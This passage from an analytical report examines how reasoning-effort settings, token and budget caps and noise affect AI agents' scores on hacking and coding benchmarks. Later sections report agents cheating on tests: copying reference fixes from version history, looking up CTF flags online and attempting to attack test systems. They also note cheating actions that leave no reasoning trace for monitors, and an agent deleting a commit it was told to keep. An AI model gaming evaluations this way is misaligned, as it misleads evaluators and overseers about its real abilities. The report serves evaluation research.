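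Only the two versions with all four kinds of junk and no obfuscation lie in the middle, where an agent's ability should make the most difference. Agents used nearly twice as many commands on the first of these as on the originals, many of them to search for the few lines that mattered. If high reasoning raised the solve rate by 20 points on both versions and had no effect on the other 22, the average over all 24 would rise by only 1.7 points, so the gain would be easy to miss in an overall score.

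The other models had some room for improvement elsewhere, since Gemini 3 Pro did visibly better than they did on several obfuscated versions. But the overall scores of four pairs are weak evidence of how much reasoning can help on challenges of intermediate difficulty.

### How the token cap ended most failed runs

In 97.9 per cent of failed runs, the agent reached the cap of 200,000 tokens before it submitted the right flag or used up its three guesses. Another 1.1 per cent ended after three wrong guesses, and the remaining 1 per cent reached a limit of 50 messages, which applied only to the InterCode challenges.

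Honarvar and colleagues describe two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on an obfuscated version of Primary Knowledge, the other Cybench challenge. The program uses RSA encryption, which normally relies on a number made by multiplying two large primes. Here the number is made from only one prime, so the message is easy to decrypt. In the successful attempt, the model recognised that the code was compressed, unpacked it and eventually found the flag. In the failed attempt, a typing error broke its first command to unpack the code. It then tried to run the program and spent tokens trying to install a missing module. It later unpacked the code, but reached the token cap just after working out that the number wasn't a product of two primes. The researchers thought it would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

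Extra reasoning could have helped such an agent by preventing the typing error, or harmed it by using up the tokens sooner. The potential harm depends on what the token cap counts. The model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, including its earlier commands and their output, and a cap can either include these repeated tokens or count only the new ones.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's commands and their output add 1,500 tokens to the conversation on each turn. The agent also uses 500 reasoning tokens per turn at a low setting and 4,000 at a high setting. The scaffold discards the reasoning after each turn, so the model never reads it again.

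If only new tokens count, a turn uses 2,000 tokens at the low setting and 5,500 at the high one. The cap of 200,000 tokens then allows 100 turns at the low setting and 36 at the high one.

If rereading the conversation also counts toward the cap, the first turn uses 1,500 tokens plus reasoning, the second 3,000 plus reasoning, and the third 4,500 plus reasoning. With *r* reasoning tokens per turn, *n* turns use 750*n*(*n* + 1) + *rn* tokens. At the low setting, the cap allows 15 turns, which use 187,500 tokens. At the high setting, it allows 13, which use 188,500. Eight times as much reasoning now reduces the number of turns by only two, because most of the tokens are used to reread the conversation.

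Honarvar and colleagues almost certainly counted tokens in the second way. They call their cap a total token limit, and they ran everything in Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect's token limit counts all tokens unless the tester chooses otherwise. That documentation dates from November 2026, nine months after the study, but the study's results also support this reading. On the obfuscated versions, where most runs failed at the cap, configurations averaged about 5 to 11 tool calls. An agent would need well over 10,000 new tokens per call to use up 200,000 that quickly. And if only new tokens had counted, many more InterCode runs would have reached the 50-message limit first, since a command and its output make two messages.

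So the cap probably didn't put high reasoning at a great disadvantage, but it was tight for every configuration. Large files make it tighter, because the agent has to read them again on every later turn. If the invented agent prints a 10,000-token file on its first turn, it gets only about ten turns at the low setting and nine at the high one. An agent whose careful reasoning would have helped on the twentieth turn reaches the cap first. Honarvar and colleagues suggest trying larger caps, as some independent evaluators have done on other cyber tests, but found the cost too high.

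The disadvantage would be greater if the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. The invented agent would then reread that reasoning too, and the cap would allow 13 turns at the low setting but only 8 at the high one.

The published tool counts don't show whether the cap held GPT-5.1 back at high reasoning. On the versions with all four kinds of junk and no renaming or obfuscation, it averaged 8.3 tool calls at high and 9.3 at its default, a drop about as large as the cap would cause. But it also made fewer calls at high on the original challenges, 3.7 against 4.7, where few runs failed. It may have needed fewer commands when it could think before issuing them.

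## Changes in both directions: effort levels on reverse-engineering challenges

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested three models on reverse-engineering challenges at different effort levels. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer challenges with each increase in effort. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model specialised for coding, solved fewer at medium effort than at their baseline, but the most at their highest setting. The researchers concluded that the effect is "non-monotonic and model-specific". But each change amounts to a handful of challenges, and the models attempted each challenge only once per setting, so chance could easily produce the same pattern.

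### The challenges and the scaffold

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. In a CTF reverse-engineering challenge, the solver gets a compiled program and a short description, and has to recover the flag.

In an invented example, a program asks for a password and prints "correct" or "wrong". The agent identifies the file type, then runs a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code. It finds the function that checks the password and sees that it combines each character with a fixed number and compares the result with a stored list. The agent then writes a script that reverses the calculation and prints the password, which is the flag. Reveree, the researchers' scoring tool, divides this work into eight stages and records which ones an agent reaches, even if it never finds the flag.

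Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models on 88 challenges. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for high school students, and 61 came from the harder NYU CTF Bench. Every model ran in the same scaffold, which Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *D-CIPHER*. A planner agent breaks the challenge into tasks and assigns them one at a time, each to a new executor agent that runs the commands and returns a summary. In the standard configuration, all the agents share a $3 budget per challenge. The planner gets at most 30 turns, and each executor gets at most 100.

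The effort sweep used only NYU challenges. The picoCTF set would have been a poor choice because the models solved most of it at their ordinary settings, and Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce 7.4 per cent of the picoCTF flags from the challenge descriptions alone. No model reproduced a complete NYU flag. Solve rates in the sweep ranged from about a quarter to a half, so they had room to rise or fall, while most of Honarvar and colleagues' altered challenges left much less room for change.

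### Converting the rates into challenges

| Model | Setting | Solve rate | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Low | 51.7% | 30 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High (default) | 48.3% | 28 of 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extra-high | 44.8% | 26 of 58 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Baseline | 24.1% | 14 of 58 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Highest | 34.5% | 20 of 58 |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 36.4% | 20 of 55 |
| GPT-5 | Highest | 43.6% | 24 of 55 |

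The rates are published, and the counts are inferred from them. For Claude Opus 4.7, 29 and 58 are the only set sizes up to 61 that give all three rates after rounding. A set of 58 is more likely, because 48.3 per cent is also the model's NYU score in the main part of the study, where the overall results fit 58 challenges but not 29. In that case, Claude Opus 4.7 solved two fewer challenges with each step in effort, or one fewer if the set had 29.

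The baselines of the two OpenAI models don't match their main NYU scores, which were 27.6 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 39.0 per cent for GPT-5. Benkraouda and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-5's main score fits 23 solves out of 59 challenges, so the sweep may have left out four challenges, three of which GPT-5 had solved.

That explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.3-Codex if both of its scores come from 58 challenges, since 27.6 per cent would be 16 solves and 24.1 per cent would be 14. The researchers may have run the baseline again for the sweep. In that case, GPT-5.3-Codex's score changed by two challenges between runs at the same setting, as much as Claude Opus 4.7's changed with each step in effort. Measured from the main scores, GPT-5.3-Codex gains four challenges instead of six, and GPT-5 gains 4.6 percentage points instead of 7.3.

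It's also unclear which effort level "baseline" refers to. If the researchers left the setting blank, GPT-5 ran at medium, its default according to Microsoft. The baseline and medium runs would then have used the same setting, and the dip at medium would be noise. If the baseline was low effort, the dip would be a difference between two effort levels. The researchers call the curve U-shaped, which fits a low-effort baseline, but elsewhere they use "baseline" to mean an unmodified run.

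"Highest" probably covers two different levels as well. GPT-5's scale ends at `high`, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists `xhigh` above it.

According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't use its separate thinking phase unless the request switches it on, and Benkraouda and colleagues don't say whether their requests did. If thinking was off, the sweep measured only how effort changes the model's visible text and tool calls, not the effect of additional hidden reasoning.

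### A paired test for a small set of challenges

When two runs use the same challenges, a paired test is more suitable than the independent standard errors used for CyberGym because it accounts for how hard each challenge is. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on statistical power in language research, describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for this kind of comparison.

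The test ignores every challenge that a model solved at both settings or at neither, since these give no reason to prefer one setting over the other. It counts only the challenges whose outcome changed. If effort makes no difference, each of those is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, calculates how often fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the real changes did. For *n* changes, of which *k* went in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)]/2ⁿ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* changes out of *n*. (If the split is exactly even, the p-value is 1.)

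Claude Opus 4.7 solved four fewer challenges at extra-high effort than at low effort. This difference could consist of, for example, seven losses and three gains. If effort had no effect and each of these ten changes was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 352/1,024 ≈ 0.34).

Seven and three are only an example, because the published rates give the net change but not the number of challenges whose results changed. The net change still sets a minimum for the p-value, which occurs when all the changes are in the same direction.

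| Comparison | Net change | p-value if none moved the other way | p-value if three moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, low to extra-high | −4 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, baseline to highest | +6 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, baseline to highest | +4 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. Claude Opus 4.7's decline and GPT-5's gain can't be significant, whatever mix of gained and lost challenges produced them. GPT-5.3-Codex's gain could be, but only if the model lost none of the challenges it had solved at baseline. A single loss would raise the p-value to 0.07. If the sets for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 29 challenges, neither result could be significant.

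A run with no losses is unlikely, because models often change their answers even when nothing else has changed. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study outside security, Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven of the 18 verdicts changed.

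Benkraouda and colleagues' own experiments suggest the same thing. They reran challenges that a model had already solved, changing only the name. On the NYU set, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 8 per cent of them, GPT-5.3-Codex 19 per cent and GPT-5 30 per cent. The researchers attribute these losses to reliance on superficial cues. Some are probably due to chance, but the researchers did not rerun the challenges unchanged to measure how many. At its 19 per cent failure rate, GPT-5.3-Codex would have lost two or three of its 14 baseline solves in any rerun with a new name.

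Claude Opus 4.7's scores fell steadily as effort increased, but the decline is too small to prove that more effort harms the model. Three scores that differ only by chance will fall in descending order one time in six. The sweep therefore doesn't establish a reliable order of effort levels for any of the three models.

It doesn't rule out a substantial effect either. If Claude Opus 4.7 did lose seven challenges and gain three, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 4. A tester would need about 280 challenges, nearly five times as many, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with the same proportions of losses and gains. Repeated attempts at each challenge would also help. Benkraouda and colleagues acknowledge that they made only one attempt per challenge, and say they preferred to spend their budget on more models,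 prompts and challenges.

### Was the limit competence or budget?

Benkraouda and colleagues argue that agents fail on hard challenges because they don't understand the program, and that more resources, including reasoning effort, rarely help. Their most direct evidence comes from rerunning failed challenges with one limit relaxed.

| Model | Change | Failures rerun | Share then solved |
|---|---|---|---|
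| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cap raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Cap raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Planner limit raised from 30 to 50 rounds | 9 | 11% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Prompted to persist | 47 | 15% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Prompted to persist and not give up | 41 | 10% |

The gains in the table are small, and the extra resources may not account for all of them, because some of the rerun challenges might have been solved on a second try without any change.

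The stages that agents reached also support the researchers' interpretation. On the NYU challenges, agents worked out which parts of the program controlled the outcome in 54 per cent of both successful and failed runs. At later stages, they recognised the program's main algorithm in 76 per cent of successful runs and 46 per cent of failed ones, and identified the conditions that a correct input must meet in 49 and 19 per cent respectively. Failed runs contained more repeated commands and more fresh analyses of the whole program. A language model judged which stages agents had reached, and it agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions, which is probably good enough for gaps this wide.

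*Towards LLM-resistant software protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' failures on 24 other reverse-engineering challenges to four weaknesses: training bias, too much trust in observations, persistence with a plan and limited context. The first three are mainly matters of judgement, while limited context is closer to a shortage of resources.

On the other hand, 85 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's failures ended at the budget cap. In the stage data, an agent that runs out of money before it recognises the algorithm looks the same as one that never would have recognised it. Raising the cap to $5 is a modest change, and Benkraouda and colleagues report that the runs that still failed either used up the larger allowance or ran into a different limit. They take this as a sign of limited competence, but it also means that a cap still stopped many of these runs. Nobody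 tested raising all the limits together or making the budget ten times as large.

Agents completed 85 per cent of their solves within five minutes, and failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. This could mean that extra time is wasted, or that challenges that need more time also need more money than the cap allows.

Higher effort probably left Claude Opus 4.7 with fewer turns before it reached the cap. This loss of turns can be larger under a dollar cap than under the token cap in Honarvar and colleagues' study, where rereading the conversation used most of the tokens. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI charges $14 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens, but $1.75 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for input the model has recently processed. A reasoning token therefore uses up much more of a dollar cap than a reread token does.

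Benkraouda and colleagues describe a similar problem when they compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5. GPT-5.4 solved fewer challenges overall, and its agents reached the budget cap after 129 executor turns, against 177 for GPT-5. The researchers blame the higher cost of each step, which meant the agents could explore less. Claude Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort may have had the same problem, but the researchers don't report turns or reasons for stopping at each effort level.

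GPT-5.3-Codex's failures also fit this explanation. It gave up in 98 per cent of them, so it usually had budget left for more reasoning. Its net gain of six challenges means that the highest setting solved at least six of its 44 baseline failures (14 per cent), about as many as the prompts to persist did. GPT-5 fits less well, because it reached the budget cap in 69 per cent of its failures yet scored higher at its highest setting. If that gain is real, the benefit of the extra reasoning outweighed the loss of turns.

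Claude Opus 4.7's low setting might also suit this scaffold. Anthropic suggests `low` for short, well-defined tasks such as those given to subagents, and D-CIPHER's executors do that kind of work. Anthropic recommends starting at `xhigh` for coding and agent work with this model, but describes it as a level for tasks that take over 30 minutes and use millions of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7's median run in the main comparison took 3.4 minutes. A single agent working on a whole challenge for an hour might respond differently to the same settings.

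An effort sweep with a much larger budget could help show whether the extra effort or the cap caused the decline. If Claude Opus 4.7 still scored lower at extra-high effort over repeated attempts, with few runs reaching the cap, the extra effort itself would be the likely cause. If the decline disappeared, the likely cause would be the cap.

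## What higher effort changes in an agent's work: an experiment on coding and terminal tasks

The cyber sweeps mostly show how many tasks a model solved at each effort level. Sun and colleagues also recorded what agents did with the extra effort, including how many calls they made, what the calls cost, how often they checked their work and whether they looked up the answer. Their experiment includes no hacking benchmark.

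### Eight models on four benchmarks

Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, are sets of maths and science questions that a model answers in a single response. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, need an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks on a Linux command line, and a script checks the result of each. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent gets a description of a real problem in an open-source project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The researchers used 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 projects, and capped each attempt at $5 and 250 model calls.

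Each agent task ran once per effort level. SWE-Bench Pro ran in two environments, the original and a corrected one that stops agents from finding the project's own fix. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning level with its highest tested level, using counts calculated from the published percentages. It leaves out runs with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Levels | Terminal-Bench, of 89 | SWE-Bench Pro, original, of 44 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected, of 44 |
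|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | `low` → `xhigh` | 44 → 63 | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | `low` → `xhigh` | 58 → 66 | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | `low` → `xhigh` | 68 → 73 | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | `low` → `xhigh` | 51 → 67 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | `high` → `max` | 64 → 64 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | `low` → `max` | 28 → 33 | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
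| Kimi K3 | `low` → `max` | 69 → 65 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | `low` → `max` | 50 → 62 | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

Higher effort usually helped, but switching reasoning off had less predictable effects. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off (`none`), as many as at `xhigh` and 16 more than at `low`. This may be because `none` wasn't its lowest effort setting. Sun and colleagues switched off thinking for those runs but don't mention setting an effort level, so the model's visible text and tool calls probably ran at its default effort level, `high`.

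### Gains and losses between levels

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at `high` and 73 at `xhigh`. At `xhigh`, it solved five tasks it had failed at `high` but failed eight it had solved, so 13 results changed. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58 per cent of the time (McNemar's test), so the drop is no evidence that `xhigh` is worse.

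Sun and colleagues similarly warn that, with one run per task, some of these losses, which they call "observed reversals", are noise. To check, they analysed runs from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, with four attempts at each of 113 tasks at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four attempts at the higher one. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels, at rates they describe as "comparable to chance".

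This stricter rule doesn't eliminate luck. If a model solves a task one time in six at both effort levels, it has about an even chance of at least one success in four attempts at each level, so the task will look like a loss about a quarter of the time.

Chance doesn't explain all the gains, though. GPT-5.6 Luna went from solving 44 Terminal-Bench tasks to solving 63. Even the least favourable combination of changes that fits those totals, 45 tasks gained and 26 lost, has a p-value of about 0.03. On DeepSWE, with two attempts per task, Luna solved 2.8 per cent of tasks at `low` and 70.6 per cent at `xhigh`, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 59.6 to 79.9 per cent.

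The lesson about noise applies directly to cyber tests, including Claude Opus 4.7's small decline on reverse-engineering challenges. The size of the gains doesn't carry over as directly, because it varied widely between models and benchmarks even within this experiment.

### Can more reasoning make a model worse?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the claim that higher effort can reduce accuracy. Its abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim. The body of the paper reports a weaker result, that higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Even if all 21 were declines, 36 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 40 per cent of the time.

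The settings were also modest. For the three Anthropic models, the researchers compared no reasoning with a 4,096-token budget, which their software labelled "high". They ran the fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, at `low` and `high`. The benchmarks covered coding, science, web browsing and customer service, and the researchers left cybersecurity for later work. Their result is good evidence that higher effort often fails to help, but not that it usually does harm.

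*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did find clear declines in accuracy, on tasks designed to produce them. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 per cent with longer reasoning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version.

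Some of the other declines they found are weaker evidence about effort settings. In one set-up, the researchers asked each question five times at the same setting and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70 to 30 per cent in this comparison, but showed no such fall when the researchers varied the requested amount of reasoning. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so a long wrong answer doesn't prove that the length caused the mistake.

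The Python distractors resemble the junk code that Honarvar and colleagues inserted into CTF challenges, so high effort could conceivably make an agent waste time on irrelevant code. This is conjecture, because Gema and colleagues used question-and-answer tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, and accuracy held up with longer reasoning on the standard arithmetic benchmarks they tried. Honarvar and colleagues' comparison gives no good evidence of such an effect.

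### Where the extra money goes

To see how effort affects cost, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where higher effort could not improve the success rate. On these tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at `low` to $1.24 at `xhigh`, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, average per task | `low` | `xhigh` |
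|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 |
| Input charges | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Output charges, including reasoning | $0.10 | $0.64 |
| Input charges per call | 1.2 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Output charges per call | 0.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The output and per-call figures are calculated from the published averages. At higher effort, the model made almost twice as many calls, and the output cost per call was about three times as high. The input cost per call also rose because the conversations were longer.

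Higher effort lengthens runs more on some tasks than on others. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents took more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding problems. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the number of turns barely changed and the agents mainly wrote more per turn. CTF work is probably closer to coding, since an agent can always run another command or try another script.

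Switching reasoning off can also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at `low`. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much, because the charges for rereading the conversation outweighed the savings on reasoning tokens. In Honarvar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 also made more tool calls on the original CTF challenges with reasoning off.

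Another reason low effort can be wasteful is that failed attempts also cost money. In one condition of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents search for the right tools, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low reasoning, more than at medium or high. As effort increased, Gemini 3.1 Pro's token use hardly changed, but the share of five-task episodes it completed rose from 55 to 100 per cent, and from 10 to 90 per cent in a harder variant.

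The effect on cost matters for any cyber test that caps spending per run. If the cost of a CTF attempt rose by the same factor of 4.5 as GPT-5.6 Sol's coding runs, an attempt that costs $0.80 at `low` would cost about $3.60 at `xhigh`. Under the $3 cap in the reverse-engineering sweep, the scaffold would stop it before it finished. The mechanism should carry over to hacking tests, but the factor of 4.5 is specific to one model on one set of fairly easy tasks.

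A program can check whether a CTF flag is right, so an agent can save money by starting at `low` and switching to `xhigh` only if it fails. With this approach, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8 per cent of DeepSWE tasks at an average cost of $3.80. When it started at `xhigh` and made a second `xhigh` attempt only after a failure, it solved 79.9 per cent at $6.04. An attacker with a limited budget might well prefer the cheaper approach, so a score at one fixed effort level may not show what an attacker could achieve with a given budget.

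### More checking, but not always of the right thing

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues used a language model to identify and count the steps in a sample of runs in which the agent planned, ran or confirmed a check. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of these steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks didn't change the outcome in either group, but they may have helped on tasks whose result changed.

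Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which verified their results were between 13 and 87 per cent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But this correlation doesn't show that verification caused the success, since an agent that is far from a solution may never have a result to verify.

An agent's own checks help only if they test what the benchmark tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest level reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the benchmark's check, while the low-effort run passed. In another task, removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 at `max` rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that the benchmark required it to keep.

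It is uncertain how higher effort changes agents' work in cyber tests. In capture-the-flag tasks, an agent that has found the correct flag has little left to verify. Agents have more reason to check their work in CyberGym, but at level 1 they can't run the patched program, so they can't repeat the benchmark's full test at any effort setting.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the project's version history could reveal the reference fix, which is the change that solved the problem in the real project. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9 per cent) at `low` effort and on 33 (75.0 per cent) at `xhigh`.

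In a task involving the Open Library project, the model with reasoning off fixed the code from the problem description in 15 calls, at a cost of $0.19. At `xhigh`, it also wrote its own fix from the description, but then searched the version history, found the official fix and copied it over its own. It ran the tests from the official fix and confirmed that its file matched the official one byte for byte. This run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. The benchmark scored both runs as successes.

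The corrected environment removes the old history and allows network access only to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at `low` and 68.2 per cent at `xhigh`, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. At `xhigh`, it solved 77.3 per cent of tasks in the original environment and 59.1 per cent in the corrected one. It solved eight tasks only in the original environment and none only in the corrected one (p = 0.008).

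The correction also reduces the apparent benefit of higher effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven more tasks at `xhigh` than at `low` in the original environment, but solved 26 at both levels in the corrected one. Across all eight models, the average gain from the lowest reasoning level to the highest fell from 26 percentage points to 8. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figures for individual models are uncertain, but the gain shrank for all eight, which is hard to attribute to chance.

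A large part of what looked like a benefit of reasoning probably came from access to the answers. But copied answers don't explain the whole difference between the environments. An agent that keeps trying blocked searches wastes calls and money, and the benchmark counts any run over $5 as a failure. The version history may also contain legitimate clues about how the code works.

### Public write-ups and cheating in CTF tests

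Many CTF challenges have public write-ups that explain the solution and often include the flag. An agent with internet access could find one, just as GPT-5.6 Sol found the reference fixes. In an invented example, a model can solve 20 of 40 challenges by itself at any effort level. It searches for write-ups on 2 of the other 20 at low effort and on 14 at high effort, and finds the flag in half of those searches. Higher effort then raises its solve rate from 52.5 to 67.5 per cent without any change in its hacking ability.

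In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman reported that agents had solved Cybench challenges by looking up flags or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3 per cent of the centre's logs. CAISI identified three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports much more cheating among 22 mostly newer models, which had a web search tool and no instruction against cheating. On 23 Cybench challenges, 78 of 210 successes (37.1 per cent) involved cheating, or about 15 per cent of all attempts. The paper's definition of cheating also includes reading the flag from the test's own files.

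*CTFusion* (2026) added web search to D-CIPHER, the scaffold from the reverse-engineering sweep. It points out that not every search is cheating, since human players also look up techniques and similar cases. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's solve rate rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent and that several of its flags came from public solutions. The rest of the gain may reflect ordinary research.

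The UK figures come from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 post about the institute's own cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, such as searching for solutions online or attacking the system that runs the test. An automated monitor found attempts to cheat by all five models.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
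|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These percentages come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no solution obtained by cheating has inflated those results.

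AISI compared models without varying effort, and its post doesn't give the effort level for any of them. It found no clear trend with capability, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the internet for solutions at the highest rate, which fits its behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro, but this doesn't show that it searches more at `xhigh` than at `low` in a cyber test. Kouremetis and colleagues didn't vary effort either. So there is good evidence that agents cheat on CTF challenges and that one model looked up far more coding answers at high effort, but it remains a conjecture that higher effort makes agents cheat more on CTF challenges.

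A sweep testing whether higher effort changes the rate of cheating would need to count cheating from agents' actions rather than their written reasoning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace for the cheating action in 87 per cent of AISI's cases, because the model itself controls when it reasons. If a model writes more reasoning at higher effort, a monitor that relies on that reasoning could detect more cheating even if the true rate were the same.

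Subtracting the cheated solves wouldn't give the right score either. In Kouremetis and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges without an instruction against cheating, and cheated on 11 of them. With a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, it solved 20 and cheated on none, so it was evidently able to solve many of the challenges where it had taken a shortcut. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol had already fixed the Open Library problem before it copied the official answer. A tester who wants to know whether effort improves hacking skill therefore has to block the shortcuts and rerun the challenges at each effort level.

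## Whether AI developers state the setting behind their cyber scores

OpenAI gives more information about effort settings than it used to, but it still doesn't state one for every cyber score. Its 2025 reports on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 give the number of attempts a model got at each hacking challenge, but the text of the cyber sections gives no effort level. In 2026 OpenAI began to report results at several levels and to name the setting behind some important tests. Anthropic, Google and other developers may do better or worse.

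OpenAI publishes these results in system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. The cards include cyber tests because the company's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

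### What the cards state

The table covers cyber tests that OpenAI ran itself and described in three of its cards. It draws only on the cards' text, so a setting listed as "not stated" could still appear in a chart label. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. ExploitBench, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym use real software vulnerabilities, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering. In Sandbox Bench, models attack software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are less capable models than GPT-6 Astra.

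| Models and test | Effort setting | Run cap | Attempts per task | Scaffold | Several levels reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, CTF | Not stated | Not stated | 16 | Unnamed | No |
| o3 and o4-mini, cyber range | Not stated | Not stated | 16 or 30, by scenario | Unnamed | No |
| GPT-5, CTF | Not stated | Not stated | 16 | Unnamed | No |
| GPT-5, cyber range | Not stated | Not stated | 30 | Unnamed | No |
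| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | "Lowest" tested | Not stated | 5 | Unnamed | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, ExploitBench | Maximum | Not stated | 5 | Unnamed | Unclear |
| GPT-6 models, newer version of ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed | Unclear |
| GPT-6 models, SEC-bench Pro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed | Unclear |
| GPT-6 models, ExploitGym | Not stated | Tokens, amount not stated | Not stated | Unnamed | Unclear |
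| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | Not stated | Not stated | 4 | Unnamed | Unclear |
| GPT-6 models, Sandbox Bench | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unnamed | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, browser and operating-system attacks | Ultra | Not stated | Not stated | Codex | No |

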